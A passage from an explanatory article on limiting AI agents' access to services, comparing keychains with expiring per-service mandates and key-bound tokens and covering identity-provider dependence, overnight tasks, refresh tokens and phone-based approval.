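|---|---|---|
| Single unlock | One password opens every item | The developer approves each key's mandate separately |
| Rule for each secret | Which programs may use it | Which service and actions it covers, and until when |
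| Prompt | When an unlisted program asks for the secret | When the agent attempts an action that needs approval |
| Lock | Closes every item at once | Each mandate expires separately |
| What the program gets | The password itself | A short-lived, key-bound token |

If credentials expire individually, the developer can let the agent's access to payments end on Friday while its access to GitHub continues, whereas locking her keychain would block both. An expired token also stops working everywhere, including in programs that have already fetched it. A payments key fetched before the keychain was locked still works.

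The mandate is a per-item rule like the keychain's access list, but it stays with the credential when someone copies it. An access list exists only on the Mac, so it doesn't restrict an API key that a thief has copied to another computer. The payments company has the mandate and can enforce it wherever a request comes from.

### Services that only offer static keys

All of this works only if the service supports it. If the shop's payments company issues only a static API key, the developer can't make the key expire after an hour or tie it to her laptop. The most she can do is replace it regularly and use a broker to keep it away from the agent.

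Ganesan allows for such services by letting the authenticator obtain older kinds of token through a broker. The authenticator never shows the token to the model and records these actions at level 1 or lower. But the token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who stole it from the broker could use it anywhere.

To make adoption easier, the design builds on methods that services already use, including OAuth, SSH and MCP. A service that already accepts key-bound tokens would have less to add, but it would still have to accept the agent's signed statements and check the mandates. A company that earns nothing from this may not do the work.

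### Reliance on an identity provider

Every service that accepts short-lived tokens depends on the server that issues them. *HDP* (2026) notes that token exchange needs an authorization server that the client can reach. If the server fails while the shop's agent is using ten-minute tokens, the agent has on average five minutes before its token expires. Tokens that last longer would keep the agent working through a short outage, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

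HDP's signed record of who authorised a task can be checked offline. The record complements access tokens but doesn't replace them, so the agent would still need a new token to continue.

A break-in at the identity provider could be much worse than an outage, because the attacker may be able to issue valid tokens in the developer's name for every service that trusts the provider, without stealing any existing credential. The program that stores refresh tokens is also an attractive target, for the same reasons as a vault of API keys. In Ganesan's design, the service itself verifies the agent's key and the developer's signature, even if it leaves policy decisions to the identity provider. This should make forgery harder, but his threat model still excludes a compromised provider.

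### Tasks that outlive their tokens

An agent that watches for failed orders from 22:00 to 06:00 needs 48 ten-minute tokens in a row, and the developer is asleep for most of them. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a token exchange normally returns no refresh token, but the authorization server may issue one if the client has to work while the user is absent. The client then holds a credential that lasts all night. Unlike with a static key, the authorization server can refuse any renewal, for example after the developer reports a problem.

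The server can make better decisions if other systems notify it of security events. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents and services subscribe to notices of such events, such as the end of a user's session, and promptly stop using the affected tokens. Ganesan's authenticator would destroy a session's keys when the identity provider revoked that session.

A long task may also need permission that nobody foresaw. Under a method called CIBA, the agent asks the authorization server for access, and the server sends a request to the user's phone. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this to a prompt in the agent's own window, because a click there doesn't by itself give the agent any authority at the service. They caution that CIBA assumes the client starts the process, which doesn't suit every case where confirmation is needed partway through a task.

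If the overnight agent discovers at 03:00 that an order needs a refund, it can ask for approval, but the developer probably won't answer until morning. She could avoid the delay by signing a mandate in advance that allows small refunds without approval. The agent could then issue those refunds for a stranger too, until the mandate expired.
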